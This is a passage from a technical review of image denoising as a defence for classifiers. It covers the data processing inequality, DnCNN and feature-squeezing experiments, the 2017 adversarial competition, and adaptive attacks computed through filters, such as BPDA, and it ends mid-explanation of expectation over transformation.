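### The data processing inequality

In all these tests except those of Geirhos and colleagues, the classifier had not trained specifically on the noise in the test images. A denoiser can help such a classifier by making the images more like those it trained on. It is less obvious why denoising should help a classifier that trained on the same noise, and a theorem of information theory seems to rule it out.

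Let y be the correct label, x the noisy image and z = D(x) the denoised one. The denoiser sees only x, so anything z reveals about y must come from x. The mutual information I(x, y) measures how much knowing x reduces the uncertainty about y. The data processing inequality states that

$$I(x,y)\;\ge\;I(z,y)$$

If cats and dogs are equally common, the label carries one bit of information. If the noisy image contains 0.6 bits about the label, the denoised image contains at most 0.6. Any sharp whiskers that a denoiser adds come from general patterns in pictures and provide no new evidence about this animal. As the first section explained, denoising also cannot raise the accuracy of the best possible classifier.

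But information in an image is useful only to a classifier that has learned to extract it, and a real classifier learns from a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer base their answer on this. In their two-class model from the first section, let N be the number of labelled examples from which the classifier estimates each class centre, d the number of dimensions, and S the square of half the distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations. With equally many examples of each class, the error rate is approximately

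$$\hat p=Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt S}{\sqrt{1+\frac1N\left(1+\frac{d}{2S}\right)+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right)$$

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With unlimited examples, the terms containing N vanish, and the error is Q(√S), the same as for an ideal classifier. With few examples, every extra dimension adds to the error in the estimated centres, so the denominator grows with d.

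Their projection into k dimensions, fewer than the original d, leaves S unchanged, so k replaces d in the formula. This makes the denominator smaller and the argument of Q larger, so the error falls for every finite N. The difficult part of the proof is deriving the formula, an approximation that becomes more accurate as the number of dimensions grows. The table gives the formula's values for centres four standard deviations apart (S = 4), where an ideal classifier errs 2.3% of the time.

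| Examples per class | Error in 1,000 dimensions | Error after projection to 100 | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 67% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 3.0% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 21% |

The projection helps most with a moderate number of training examples. With one example per class, the classifier has learned too little to benefit much, and with a thousand, few avoidable errors remain. Turgeman and Tirer also proved that the largest share of errors the projection can remove, over all values of N, grows as the classes become better separated, so the maximum relative gain is larger on fairly clean data than on very noisy data.

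Turgeman and Tirer show how to learn such a projection from unlabelled data in their model. The theorem does not cover denoisers for photographs, so they tested one separately.

### DnCNN in front of a small classifier

Their denoiser was DnCNN, a neural network that Kai Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. DnCNN estimates the noise in an image rather than the clean image, and then subtracts it. If R(x) is its estimate of the noise in x, the denoised image is

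$$D(x)=x-R(x)$$

When an image already resembles the clean original, a network can more easily predict the noise to remove than reproduce the whole picture. Rafiee and Farhang pointed out that subtracting the predicted noise suits Gaussian noise better than salt-and-pepper noise.

Turgeman and Tirer added Gaussian noise of equal strength to the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. They trained one ResNet-18 classifier on the noisy images and another on denoised versions of them. Each error rate is the average of six training runs.

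| Labelled training images | σ = 0.25, noisy | σ = 0.25, denoised | σ = 0.4, noisy | σ = 0.4, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| 10,000 | 46.2% | 42.4% | 54.7% | 49.6% |
| 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% | 45.4% | 43.2% |

Denoising helped in every case, and the pattern matches the theory. At σ = 0.25, it removed 11% of the errors with 1,000 training images, 18% with 5,000 and 5% with 35,000. At σ = 0.4, the largest share it removed was less than 18%.

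The gains from denoising are small compared with the accuracy lost to noise. The same classifier reached 90% accuracy on clean images. At σ = 0.25 with 35,000 training images, noise lowered its accuracy by about 26 points, and denoising restored 2 points.

The comparison also favours the denoiser, because DnCNN trained on 15,000 clean images that the classifier never saw. When the classifier had only 5,000 labelled images, the complete system with the denoiser had learned from four times as many. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the extra images rather than from denoising.

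Turgeman and Tirer partly address this with a control that needs no clean targets. They trained DnCNN with Stein's formula, the one that SureShrink uses to choose wavelet thresholds. For an image of d values, the training loss is

$$\lVert D(x)-x\rVert^2-d\sigma^2+2\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial D(x)_i}{\partial x_i}$$

The first term penalises the network for changing the noisy image. The last term penalises it for letting changes in a pixel pass through to the output, since noise would pass through in the same way. A network that returned its input unchanged would have a loss of dσ², which is the amount of noise it failed to remove. On average over the noise, the loss equals the true squared error if the noise is Gaussian and σ is known.

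The control's results were similar to those with clean targets, so the gain does not require clean pictures. But denoising may not be the best use of extra unlabelled pictures. In another experiment, Turgeman and Tirer used 45,000 noisy, unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to train an encoder, a network that summarises a picture as 256 numbers, and then trained a small classifier on the summaries. This removed a larger share of the errors than denoising did. On Mini-ImageNet, a harder collection with 100 classes, an encoder cut the error from 80.0% to 48.7% with 5,000 labelled images and Gaussian noise of 50 levels out of 255. With 50,000 labelled images, the error fell only from 40.1% to 36.6%.

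An encoder discards most of the information in an image, which does not matter if the only goal is to classify it. A denoiser makes more sense when people also want to look at the image, or when another program has to locate objects in it.

### Filter at test time, train on noise, or train on filtered images

An engineer facing noisy images has three main options. The first is to filter the images at test time without changing the classifier, as Hosseini and colleagues did. The second is to train the classifier on noisy images. The third is to denoise both the training and test images, as Turgeman and Tirer did.

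In Diamond and colleagues' simulation of a phone camera in dim light, retraining the classifier on noisy images helped far more than filtering alone, and training a denoiser and classifier together helped most. Turgeman and Tirer's results suggest that denoising still helps when the classifier is trained on noisy images, especially when labelled images are scarce. But Geirhos and colleagues' results show that a classifier trained on one kind of noise may fail on another.

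Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026) tested classical filters under impulse noise in *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*. They reduced the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset to pure black and white and trained on 750 examples of each digit. Without noise, every system they tested exceeded 96% accuracy.

The accuracy of a convolutional network trained only on clean images fell to chance at a noise level of 0.15. With a bilateral filter in front of it, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, the network did about as well as systems that stayed above 80% accuracy up to a level of 0.3. When both networks were trained on images with a noise level of 0.2, the one with the filter still reached 88% at a level of 0.35, well ahead of the one without.

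The convolutional network was a weak baseline, however. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, kept about 69% accuracy at a noise level of 0.2 with no filter and no noise in its training images. Tsybina and colleagues tested classical filters only with the convolutional network, so the results do not show how much a filter would help the transformer.

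This also complicates their main result. They propose a different preprocessing step that simulates spiking neurons and astrocytes, a type of support cell in the brain. Combined with the transformer, it reached about 88% accuracy at a noise level of 0.35 after training on clean images only. A variant stayed above 95%, but its memory was restricted to a subset of the classes chosen in advance, an advantage the filters did not have.

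Mean, median and bilateral filters performed about equally well in these tests, although the median filter is far better at restoring grey-scale images with salt-and-pepper noise. The results were probably similar because all the pixels in the test images were black or white, so damaged ones did not stand out. On such images, the median filter sets each pixel to the majority colour in its window, and the mean filter records the share of white pixels, from which a network can calculate the majority.

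Some newer methods denoise and classify an image jointly. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) replaced 15% or 30% of the pixels with random noise and used diffusion models to refine the image and the class scores together. This beat all the alternatives on every image collection except MNIST, where another restoration method did slightly better. Refining the scores may add little on such simple images.

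Training a restoration method for recognition can matter more than the visual quality of its output. *Restore What Matters* tested a system that recognises people in degraded images. Restoration raised its success at confirming a claimed identity from 62.6% to 63.5%. But the share of database searches that placed the right person in the top 20 fell from 87.2% to 86.5%, and the share of missed matches in a stricter search test rose from 51.2% to 51.6%. Averaged over the three measures, restoration made almost no difference. Adjusting restoration and recognition to each other improved the average by 1 point over the degraded images. The images had several kinds of degradation, so the figures do not isolate the effect of removing noise.

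### A denoiser for the wrong noise

All three options become harder when the noise is unknown. A denoiser designed for another kind of noise may leave the damage in place or remove real detail. In Goodman and Wei's tests, the median filter gave lower accuracy than the Gaussian-weighted average on Gaussian noise and higher accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise.

Nocerino and colleagues measured how much PSNR is lost when a denoiser does not suit the noise. They divided 36 denoisers into four overlapping groups and, within each group, compared the best all-round denoiser with the best denoiser for each image. The all-round denoiser's PSNR was about 1 to 2.5 dB lower on average, but the difference ranged from 0.04 to 15.8 dB depending on the type of noise. Impulse noise and stripes were among the types with the largest differences.

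SCUNet, a large neural network, was the best all-round denoiser of the 36, but it left most of the impulses in place on a photograph with 8% impulse noise. A much smaller network did better, although it had been trained only on 5% impulse noise. All the released networks in SCUNet's group had been trained only on Gaussian or real camera noise.

Nocerino and colleagues found that choosing a suitable denoiser is easier without identifying the noise first. Their method finds the most similar calibration image and reuses the denoiser that worked best on it. The nearest match had the same noise in only 60% of cases, but the same best denoiser in 83% to 89%. For example, a median filter is a good choice for impulse noise at many densities, so the exact density does not matter.

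On kinds and mixtures of noise absent from the calibration set, the method gained between 1.0 and 1.6 dB over the best all-round denoiser in three of the four groups. It made no measurable difference in the fourth, where all the networks had trained on similar noise. It also beat a classifier that identifies the noise type, mainly because many images contained two types and the classifier could identify only one.

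Trying every denoiser and scoring the results worked less well. One of the scores, Stein's formula, assumes Gaussian noise and tended to rank the worse denoisers higher on impulse and correlated noise. An automatic system that relied on it would therefore fail on the images where a good choice matters most.

Nocerino and colleagues measured only PSNR, which does not reliably predict accuracy. If a filter's PSNR is several decibels lower because it leaves black and white dots all over an image, the dots would probably hurt most classifiers trained on clean pictures. If two smoothing filters differ by half a decibel, the one with the higher PSNR could give higher or lower accuracy.

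Their method did worst on mild noise. When the noise was weaker than anything in the calibration set, it recovered only a quarter to a third of the possible gain, because it chose denoisers meant for stronger noise, and these smoothed away detail. A system that mostly receives nearly clean photographs therefore needs examples with very mild noise in its calibration set, and the option of leaving an image unfiltered.

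## Filters against attacks that ignore them

A denoiser suited to the noise can restore some of the accuracy lost to random noise. Researchers hoped that the same filters would also remove an attacker's changes, even though these do not come from a noise distribution. Most early tests used static attacks, which are computed against the classifier alone, and in many of them a simple filter did surprisingly well.

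### Why a chosen change does more than noise

In the first section's toy classifier, which added up weighted pixel values, a chosen change moved the score far more than a random one of the same size. The same holds for any linear classifier. Suppose it gives an image x of d values the score w·x and changes its label when the score falls below some limit. A change δ of length r then moves the score by

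$$w\cdot\delta=r\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the change and the weights. An attacker who knows the weights lines the change up with them and moves the score by the full r‖w‖. A random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one. The typical size of cos θ is then 1/√d, and the score moves by only about r‖w‖/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a random change has to be 388 times as long to do the same damage.

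Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d, so it typically moves the score by σ‖w‖. A chosen perturbation does the same with a length of just σ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned this into a link between errors in noise and adversarial examples. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

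$$\ell=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, which is 24 times as far.

The formula also explains why high accuracy on noisy images gives so little protection. To double that distance to 0.46, the classifier would have to cut its error rate at the same noise level from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. A distance of 1 would require an error rate below 1 in 10²³.

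Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how far they depart from the linear formula. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step gradient attack that starts at a random point within the budget. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the relationship between σ and the distance to the nearest error was close to the linear prediction. The network that departed most from the prediction had been trained on adversarial examples, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

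A theorem about Gaussian distributions gives a related result for any classifier, including one with a denoiser in front. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from a mislabeled image. This result applies to noisy images, and the evidence for clean images comes from the experiment.

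### Are perturbations high-frequency?

Adversarial perturbations often look like fine grain, which suggests that a smoothing filter should remove them. In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022) compared the wavelet coefficients of clean and attacked images. The attacks had changed the fine-detail coefficients most and the coarse averages least. Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in *Trans-defense*.

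However, Nayak and colleagues plotted normalised changes. Photographs have large coarse coefficients and small fine ones, so if each change were divided by the size of the clean coefficient, even a perturbation of equal strength at every scale would look concentrated in the fine detail. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that people may simply notice the high frequencies more. They add that blurring a perturbation often reveals a substantial low-frequency part.

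Another experiment by Nayak and colleagues shows that attacks can work through the coarse part alone. They removed every fine coefficient from CIFAR-10 images, which cut accuracy on clean images to 31.2%. Accuracy under attack was 4.7%, but it would have been close to 31.2% if the attack had needed the fine detail. Their attacker had trained a substitute network on the filtered system's outputs, so the perturbations may have shifted towards lower frequencies than usual. The result is therefore better evidence of what an attacker can do than of how an ordinary static attack behaves.

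### Why a filter may still help

Some perturbations resemble noise that filters handle well. An attack with an L0 budget changes a few pixels by a large amount, much as salt-and-pepper noise does, and a median filter replaces isolated outliers from either source.

Small changes spread over the whole image can also be fragile because many attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label, so they stop just past the point where it flips. Suppose an image has a score of 1, the label changes below 0, and the attack brings the score down to −0.01. A filter that weakens the perturbation by only 2% brings the score back above 0. If the attacker continues to −1, the filter has to remove half of the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues note that rounding pixels to 8 bits can sometimes defeat an attack that minimises the size of its perturbation.

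### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested two simple filters on this basis. The first reduces the number of brightness levels. To keep i bits, it multiplies each value on the 0-to-1 scale by 2^i − 1, rounds the result, and divides by the same number. The second is a median filter, usually with a window of only 2×2 pixels. Four values have no single middle one, so the filter takes the third smallest. In the summary by He and colleagues, rounding should remove small changes to many pixels, and the median filter should remove large changes to a few.

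Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the filter. They attacked 100 correctly classified images from each of three collections. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction harms classification, and the basic iterative method (BIM) does this repeatedly in small steps. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's three attacks (CW) search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. Ranges cover two choices of the wrong label the attacker aimed for.

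| Attack (measure it limits) | No filter | Rounding to 4 bits | 2×2 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L-infinity) | 1 | 5 | 22 |
| BIM (L-infinity) | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| CW (L-infinity) | 0 | 66–79 | 75–81 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 11 | 44 | 72 |
| CW (L2) | 3–10 | 82–84 | 81–84 |
| CW (L0) | 0 | 38–67 | 85 |
| Average over attacks | 2.8 | 52.1 | 68.1 |
| No attack | 69.7 | 68.0 | 65.4 |

The rows for accuracy with and without an attack use different images, so the median filter's higher average under attack can't be compared directly with its accuracy without an attack. The network had classified all the attacked images correctly before the attack, so 68.1% means that almost a third were still wrong after filtering. On CIFAR-10, the median filter raised average accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 77.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%.

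The L0 results fit the comparison with salt-and-pepper noise. On ImageNet, the L0 attack changed 0.3% to 0.5% of the pixels, so a 2×2 window seldom held more than one changed pixel unless the changed pixels were side by side. Rounding did much worse against this attack, particularly on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 7% to 10% with rounding and 85% to 88% with the median filter.

The filters worked far better against attacks that minimise the perturbation than against FGSM and BIM, which use the whole perturbation budget. On ImageNet, the BIM perturbations were about as long as those of the CW attack for L-infinity, but the median filter restored only 28% of the BIM images, compared with 75% to 81% for CW. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was also higher under BIM, at 99.7% compared with 81% to 90%, which suggests that the BIM images lay deeper inside the wrong class. That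 cannot be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the filter again worked less well against BIM even though the network's confidence was no higher.

Rounding pixel values to four bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. If an attack raises every value by 2, most values round to the same level as before, but about 2 in 17 cross a rounding threshold and jump by 17. The average change is still 2, so rounding would not weaken the attack on a linear score. However, rounding also adds an error of up to 8 to each value. This is larger than the attack's change and may be enough to move an image back over a classification boundary it has only just crossed.

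In handwritten digits, almost all pixels are close to black or white, so rounding them to one bit removes any change smaller than half the scale. On the MNIST digits, rounding restored every image changed by the CW L-infinity attack but none changed by the CW L0 attack, because the L0 attack had moved pixels from one end of the scale to the other.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, repeated the median test on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. Against attacks that aimed for any wrong label, the filter raised accuracy from 0% to between 82% and 94% on MNIST and to between 66% and 71% on CIFAR-10. They point out that the filter works so well partly because these attacks change the image as little as possible. The size of the benefit varied, however. Against one version of the L2 attack on MNIST, the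 2×2 median filter gave 88% accuracy in these tests but 51% in the earlier ones, which used 100 images and a different set-up.

Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a filter alone. An attacker who knows that the system rounds to one bit can submit a picture that looks uniformly grey, with values of 0.49 and 0.51, and the rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. They proposed instead to run the classifier g on both the original and the filtered image, and to reject the image if the two sets of class scores differ too much:

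$$\text{score}=\lVert g(x)-g(\text{squeeze}(x))\rVert_1$$

If the original gets 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the filtered version gets the reverse, the differences add up to a score of 1.6. Several filters combined detected 98% of the attacked images on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while rejecting about 5% of ordinary images. With a weaker CIFAR-10 network and only the median filter, the detector caught 95% of attacked images but rejected 20% of ordinary ones, because that network's scores were unstable even without an attack. Xu and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the filter, leaving that for later work, and He and colleagues soon showed that such attackers could defeat it.

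### The 2017 competition

A researcher who tests their own filter also chooses the attacks, and may not choose the most damaging ones. To avoid this, Google Brain organised a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), where independent teams submitted attacks and defences. Kurakin and colleagues describe how the organisers collected new photographs with ImageNet labels, gave the teams 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. The organisers ran every attack on the secret images, then ran every defence on all the attacked images.

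The winning defence in the competition was a denoiser. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that denoising can be effective in practice when the attacker doesn't know about it, but that defences of this kind, which include median filtering and JPEG compression, fail against an attacker who knows they are there. The competition was a harder test than one run by a filter's own designer, since the attacking teams wanted to win and could guess that some opponents would use filters. But each attack produced one set of images for all the defences, so no team computed its attack through the particular denoiser it faced.

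### Pixel deflection and wavelet selection

In 2018, Prakash and colleagues proposed pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then thresholds the image's wavelet coefficients. The replacements break up the attacker's pattern, and the thresholding smooths out both the replacements and what remains of the pattern. If the classifier's score were linear in the pixels, replacing 1% of them at random would remove only about 1% of the attack's effect. That would be enough to correct an image just past the decision boundary, but any further benefit has to come from the wavelet step or the nonlinearity of real networks.

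Ford and colleagues later tested pixel deflection in Gaussian noise, along with JPEG compression, reduced bit depth, a learned denoiser and other published defences. By their analysis, a defence that moves errors farther from clean images should also reduce errors in noise. None of these defences did better in noise than the undefended network. The test takes little compute and needs no attack, but it can miss a real improvement. Ford and colleagues found that one network, trained on adversarial versions of MNIST images, resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise.

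Nayak and colleagues used wavelets to protect a network whose owner discloses neither its weights nor its training data. Their filter splits the image into coarse and fine coefficients at two scales. It keeps all the coarse ones and the largest 16% of the fine ones, and sets the rest to zero. This amounts to hard thresholding with a threshold that adapts to each image. To choose the percentage, they generated synthetic images, attacked them, and increased the share of fine coefficients kept until the number of labels that survived filtering stopped rising noticeably.

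On CIFAR-10, the filter raised accuracy under PGD from 4.5% to 24.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.6% to 77.9%. The attacker had trained a smaller substitute network to imitate the whole system, including the filter, so the attack was not purely static. When the substitute had the same architecture as the protected network, the filter raised accuracy only from 2.2% to 14.0%, so the better imitation reduced the filter's benefit by almost half. Adding a network that restores lost detail raised accuracy to 42.7% against the smaller substitute and 31.7% against the matching one, but lowered clean accuracy further, to 73.8%.

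### Patterns wider than the window

An attack can resist a small filter without any knowledge of it. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) built attacks from the functions that film and game artists use to generate textures such as marble or cloud. One of them, Perlin noise, blends random slopes at the points of a grid into a smooth surface, and a sine function then turns the surface into light and dark bands. Four numbers control the result, so an attacker can search for an effective pattern with very few queries and no gradients.

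With changes of up to 16 levels out of 255, the search fooled the Inception v3 network on 91.6% of the ImageNet pictures it had classified correctly, after an average of seven queries per success. Co and colleagues also used only 50 images to choose a single pattern that had an evasion rate of 71.4% on 5,000 others.

A median filter, tried as a first defence, only partly stopped the attack, probably because it erases only lines that are narrow compared with its window. Broader bands survive, and a wider window would erase parts of the picture too.

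### Filter defences from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose filters as defences, and the first thing to check in a new result is whether they computed the attack through the filter. Pramanick and colleagues do not say that they did this for Trans-defense. Their denoiser is a neural network that combines the image with its wavelet coefficients at three scales. They train it on attacked images, then retrain the classifier on the denoised images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 83.3% with retraining and 74.8% without it.

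These figures are best read as results against static attacks. Pramanick and colleagues compare them with 64.8% for adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. The comparison may be unequal because an adversarially trained classifier has no separate filter for an attack to ignore. They list the same clean accuracy, 92.1%, for every defence. This appears to be the original classifier's accuracy, so it remains unclear how much the denoiser reduces accuracy on undisturbed images.

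*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) addresses a different attack, in which the attacker replaces small square patches of the picture with any pattern. Its filter is a median for colour pixels. For each window, the filter finds the colour with the smallest total distance to its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours that are close by and similar in colour. It combines windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and a vision transformer then classifies many partial views of the result.

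Khanal and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 46.3% against four patches, each covering 1% of an ImageNet picture, compared with 31.2% for a similar system without the filter. They computed the patches by following the gradient of "a classifier M" but do not specify whether M included the filter, so this could also be a static attack.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about these results. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide. For around half of its pixels, even the 7-pixel window lies entirely inside the patch, so the filter can smooth the attacker's pattern there but cannot replace it with pixels from the real picture. The reported accuracy on clean pictures also falls from 85.1% with one such patch to 79.8% with four, although clean pictures contain no patches and the number should not affect them.

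In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) did compute their attacks through the filter. They add Gaussian noise to each image, pass the result repeatedly through a bilateral filter, and build both steps into the network as a layer, so the attacker's gradient includes them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, for changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. The last column is for an attack that averages its gradient over random draws of the noise.

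| Pre-processing | No attack | Attack through the pre-processing | Attack that also averages over the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |

Unlike the median filter in the static results on the same collection, the filter alone was almost useless here. It helped only when combined with the noise, and an attack that averaged over the noise roughly halved the benefit. That attack used two random draws per step, so more draws might lower the last figure further. On ten classes of larger ImageNet pictures, with half the budget, the bilateral filter alone did better, raising accuracy from 10.9% to 27.0%, but adding it to the noise brought no further gain.

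Stalder and colleagues also combined their pre-processing with adversarial training. On one large network, it raised accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks from 64.4% to 73.1%, or 70.9% when the attacks averaged over the noise. They suspect that part of the benefit at larger attack budgets arises because the filter obstructs the attacker's gradient without making errors rarer. An attack they designed to get around this reduced the advantage at those budgets but did not eliminate it.

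## Attacks computed through the filter

A filter followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, F(D(x)), and an attacker who knows both parts can attack the combination like any other network. A static test cannot show how well the combination would resist such an attack. *MissClick* (2026) reports a static test on models that choose where to click on a screen. JPEG compression and a slight blur each cut one attack's success rate from 75% to below 21%, but the attack was computed without either step. According to the paper, this result does not establish robustness to an attack optimised through them.

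### The gradient of a filter

A white-box attack needs to know how the loss changes when a pixel changes. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L\bigl(F(D(x)),y\bigr)=J_D(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z L\bigl(F(z),y\bigr)\Big|_{z=D(x)}$$

The right-hand factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient, taken at the filtered image z. The left-hand factor, J_D, is a table of how much each output pixel of the filter changes per unit change in each input pixel. For a 3×3 mean filter, the entries are 1/9 inside the window and zero elsewhere.

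The toy classifier from the first section shows what an attacker gains by including the filter in the calculation. By matching changes of 0.1 to the classifier's weights of +1 or −1, an attacker could move its score by 78.4. If the signs of the weights are random and a 3×3 mean filter is applied first, the same attack moves the score by only about 8.7, because neighbouring changes cancel. But an attacker who matches each change to the average weight in the surrounding 3×3 square moves it by about 21.4. In a static test, the filter would therefore appear to weaken attacks by a factor of nine, when the true factor is less than four. If the weights are equal over regions much wider than the window, the filter hardly weakens the attack.

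A median filter passes the gradient only to the pixel it selects. Suppose a window holds the values 50, 52, 53, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63 and 255. Raising the 58 by 1 raises the median by 1, while equally small changes to the other eight values leave it unchanged. Once an attack pushes that pixel past 60, a different pixel becomes the median and receives the gradient at the next step. Each pixel lies in nine windows and may be the median of several or none.

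Smooth changes pass through a median filter without any such complication. If every pixel in a window rises by the same constant c, their order stays the same, and so

$$\mathrm{med}(x_1+c,\dots,x_9+c)=\mathrm{med}(x_1,\dots,x_9)+c$$

A change that varies slowly across the picture is nearly constant within each filter window, so the filter leaves it almost intact. *Guessing Smart* (2018) uses such changes in its attack, drawing trial steps from smooth Perlin noise patterns. It hypothesises that these patterns succeed more often because defences mainly filter out fine-grained changes.

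Soft thresholding lets a change through wherever a wavelet coefficient exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 50, a coefficient of 63.5 becomes 13.5. If an attacker adds 5 before filtering, the result is 18.5, so the full change survives. Adding 5 to a coefficient of 20 has no effect, because both 20 and 25 become zero. For a fixed threshold, the attacker's gradient is therefore the classifier's gradient with the zeroed coefficients left out. The filter does not threshold the averages that remain after the last round of the transform. Four rounds of the Haar transform leave one average for each block of 16×16 pixels, so an attacker can lighten or darken each block separately without losing any of the change.

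### The median filter inside the attacked network

He and colleagues attacked the median filter in this way in 2017, soon after Xu and colleagues had proposed it as a defence. They drew 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, discarded those that the classifier got wrong, and searched for a small change that would make the system misread the filtered image. The search minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\,J\bigl(F(D(x')),y\bigr)$$

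where J is a penalty for failing to fool the classifier and c sets its weight. Their software had no median filter, so they wrote one and made it part of the network.

The attack succeeded on every image with every filter tested. The table gives the average L2 length of the change on MNIST for some window sizes.

| Median filter | Average change (L2) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.38 |
| 1×2 | 1.51 |
| 2×2 | 1.57 |
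| 3×3 | 1.29 |
| 1×5 | 0.93 |
| 5×5 | 0.61 |

The 2×2 filter made the attacker use slightly larger changes. The 3×3 filter, which had given Xu and colleagues their best accuracy on these digits, did not, and the 5×5 filter cut the change needed by more than half. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed was 0.214 without a filter and 0.205 with a 2×2 median filter. Spread over an image's 3,072 values, both amount to about one brightness level out of 255. Against static attacks, the same kind of filter had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from almost zero to 77%.

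He et al. do not explain why the larger filter made the attack easier, but the way a median works suggests two reasons. First, a 5×5 median erases strokes up to two pixels wide, so what remains of a thin digit may depend on windows in which bright and dark pixels are almost tied. Second, a median can enlarge a change. If one pixel is the median of nine windows, raising it by 0.2 raises nine output pixels by 0.2, and the L2 length of the change grows from 0.2 to 0.6. With a 5×5 window, the length can grow up to fivefold, whereas a mean filter never lengthens a change.

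Rounding to fewer brightness levels did better. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. He and colleagues therefore ran the search on the network without rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled the classifier, and repeated the search from several random starting points. On MNIST, the average change rose to 3.86 with one bit but only to 1.43 with three bits. On CIFAR-10, three bits raised it from 0.214 to 0.945.

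These figures may overstate how well rounding protects a classifier, since a search that cannot account for the rounding can easily miss smaller changes. The attack by He and colleagues on Xu and colleagues' complete detector also suggests this. To pass this detector, an attacked image generally has to fool the classifier as it is, after rounding and after median filtering. Yet the attack again succeeded on every image, and on CIFAR-10 the average change was 0.601, less than for rounding alone. The attacked images also had a lower average disagreement score than untouched photographs (0.168 compared with 0.225).

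On MNIST, the detector did raise the average change an attack needed, to 4.76, or 23% more than with one-bit rounding alone. Warren He and colleagues tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one and found little sign of this elsewhere either. Combining three other published detectors raised the change needed on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18.

### A substitute gradient and an average

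Many denoisers are harder to attack using gradients than a median filter is. Some round their values, some make random choices, and some repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the resulting gradients obfuscated. Such a defence stops an attacker from following the gradient to images that the classifier gets wrong, but those images may still exist.

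For denoisers without a usable gradient, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image through the real denoiser and the classifier, then works backwards as if the denoiser had left the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x F(D(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x F(x)\Big|_{x=D(\hat x)}$$

A useful denoiser has to return something close to its input, so treating the two as equal when computing the gradient is often a fair approximation. For example, rounding to four bits turns a pixel of 0.49 into 7/15, or 0.467. If the classifier's gradient there favours a brighter pixel, the attacker raises the original to 0.50 and then to 0.51, which rounds to 8/15, or 0.533. The true gradient through the rounding step was zero, but the approximation gave the right direction.

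If the denoiser changes the image a lot, the attacker can use any other differentiable function that imitates it, but only in the backward step. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward step as well made the attack many times less effective, and useless against some defences. Because its gradients are slightly inaccurate, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

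For random denoisers, they used expectation over transformation, or EOT. If t is one random version of the denoiser, the attacker averages the gradient over m draws:

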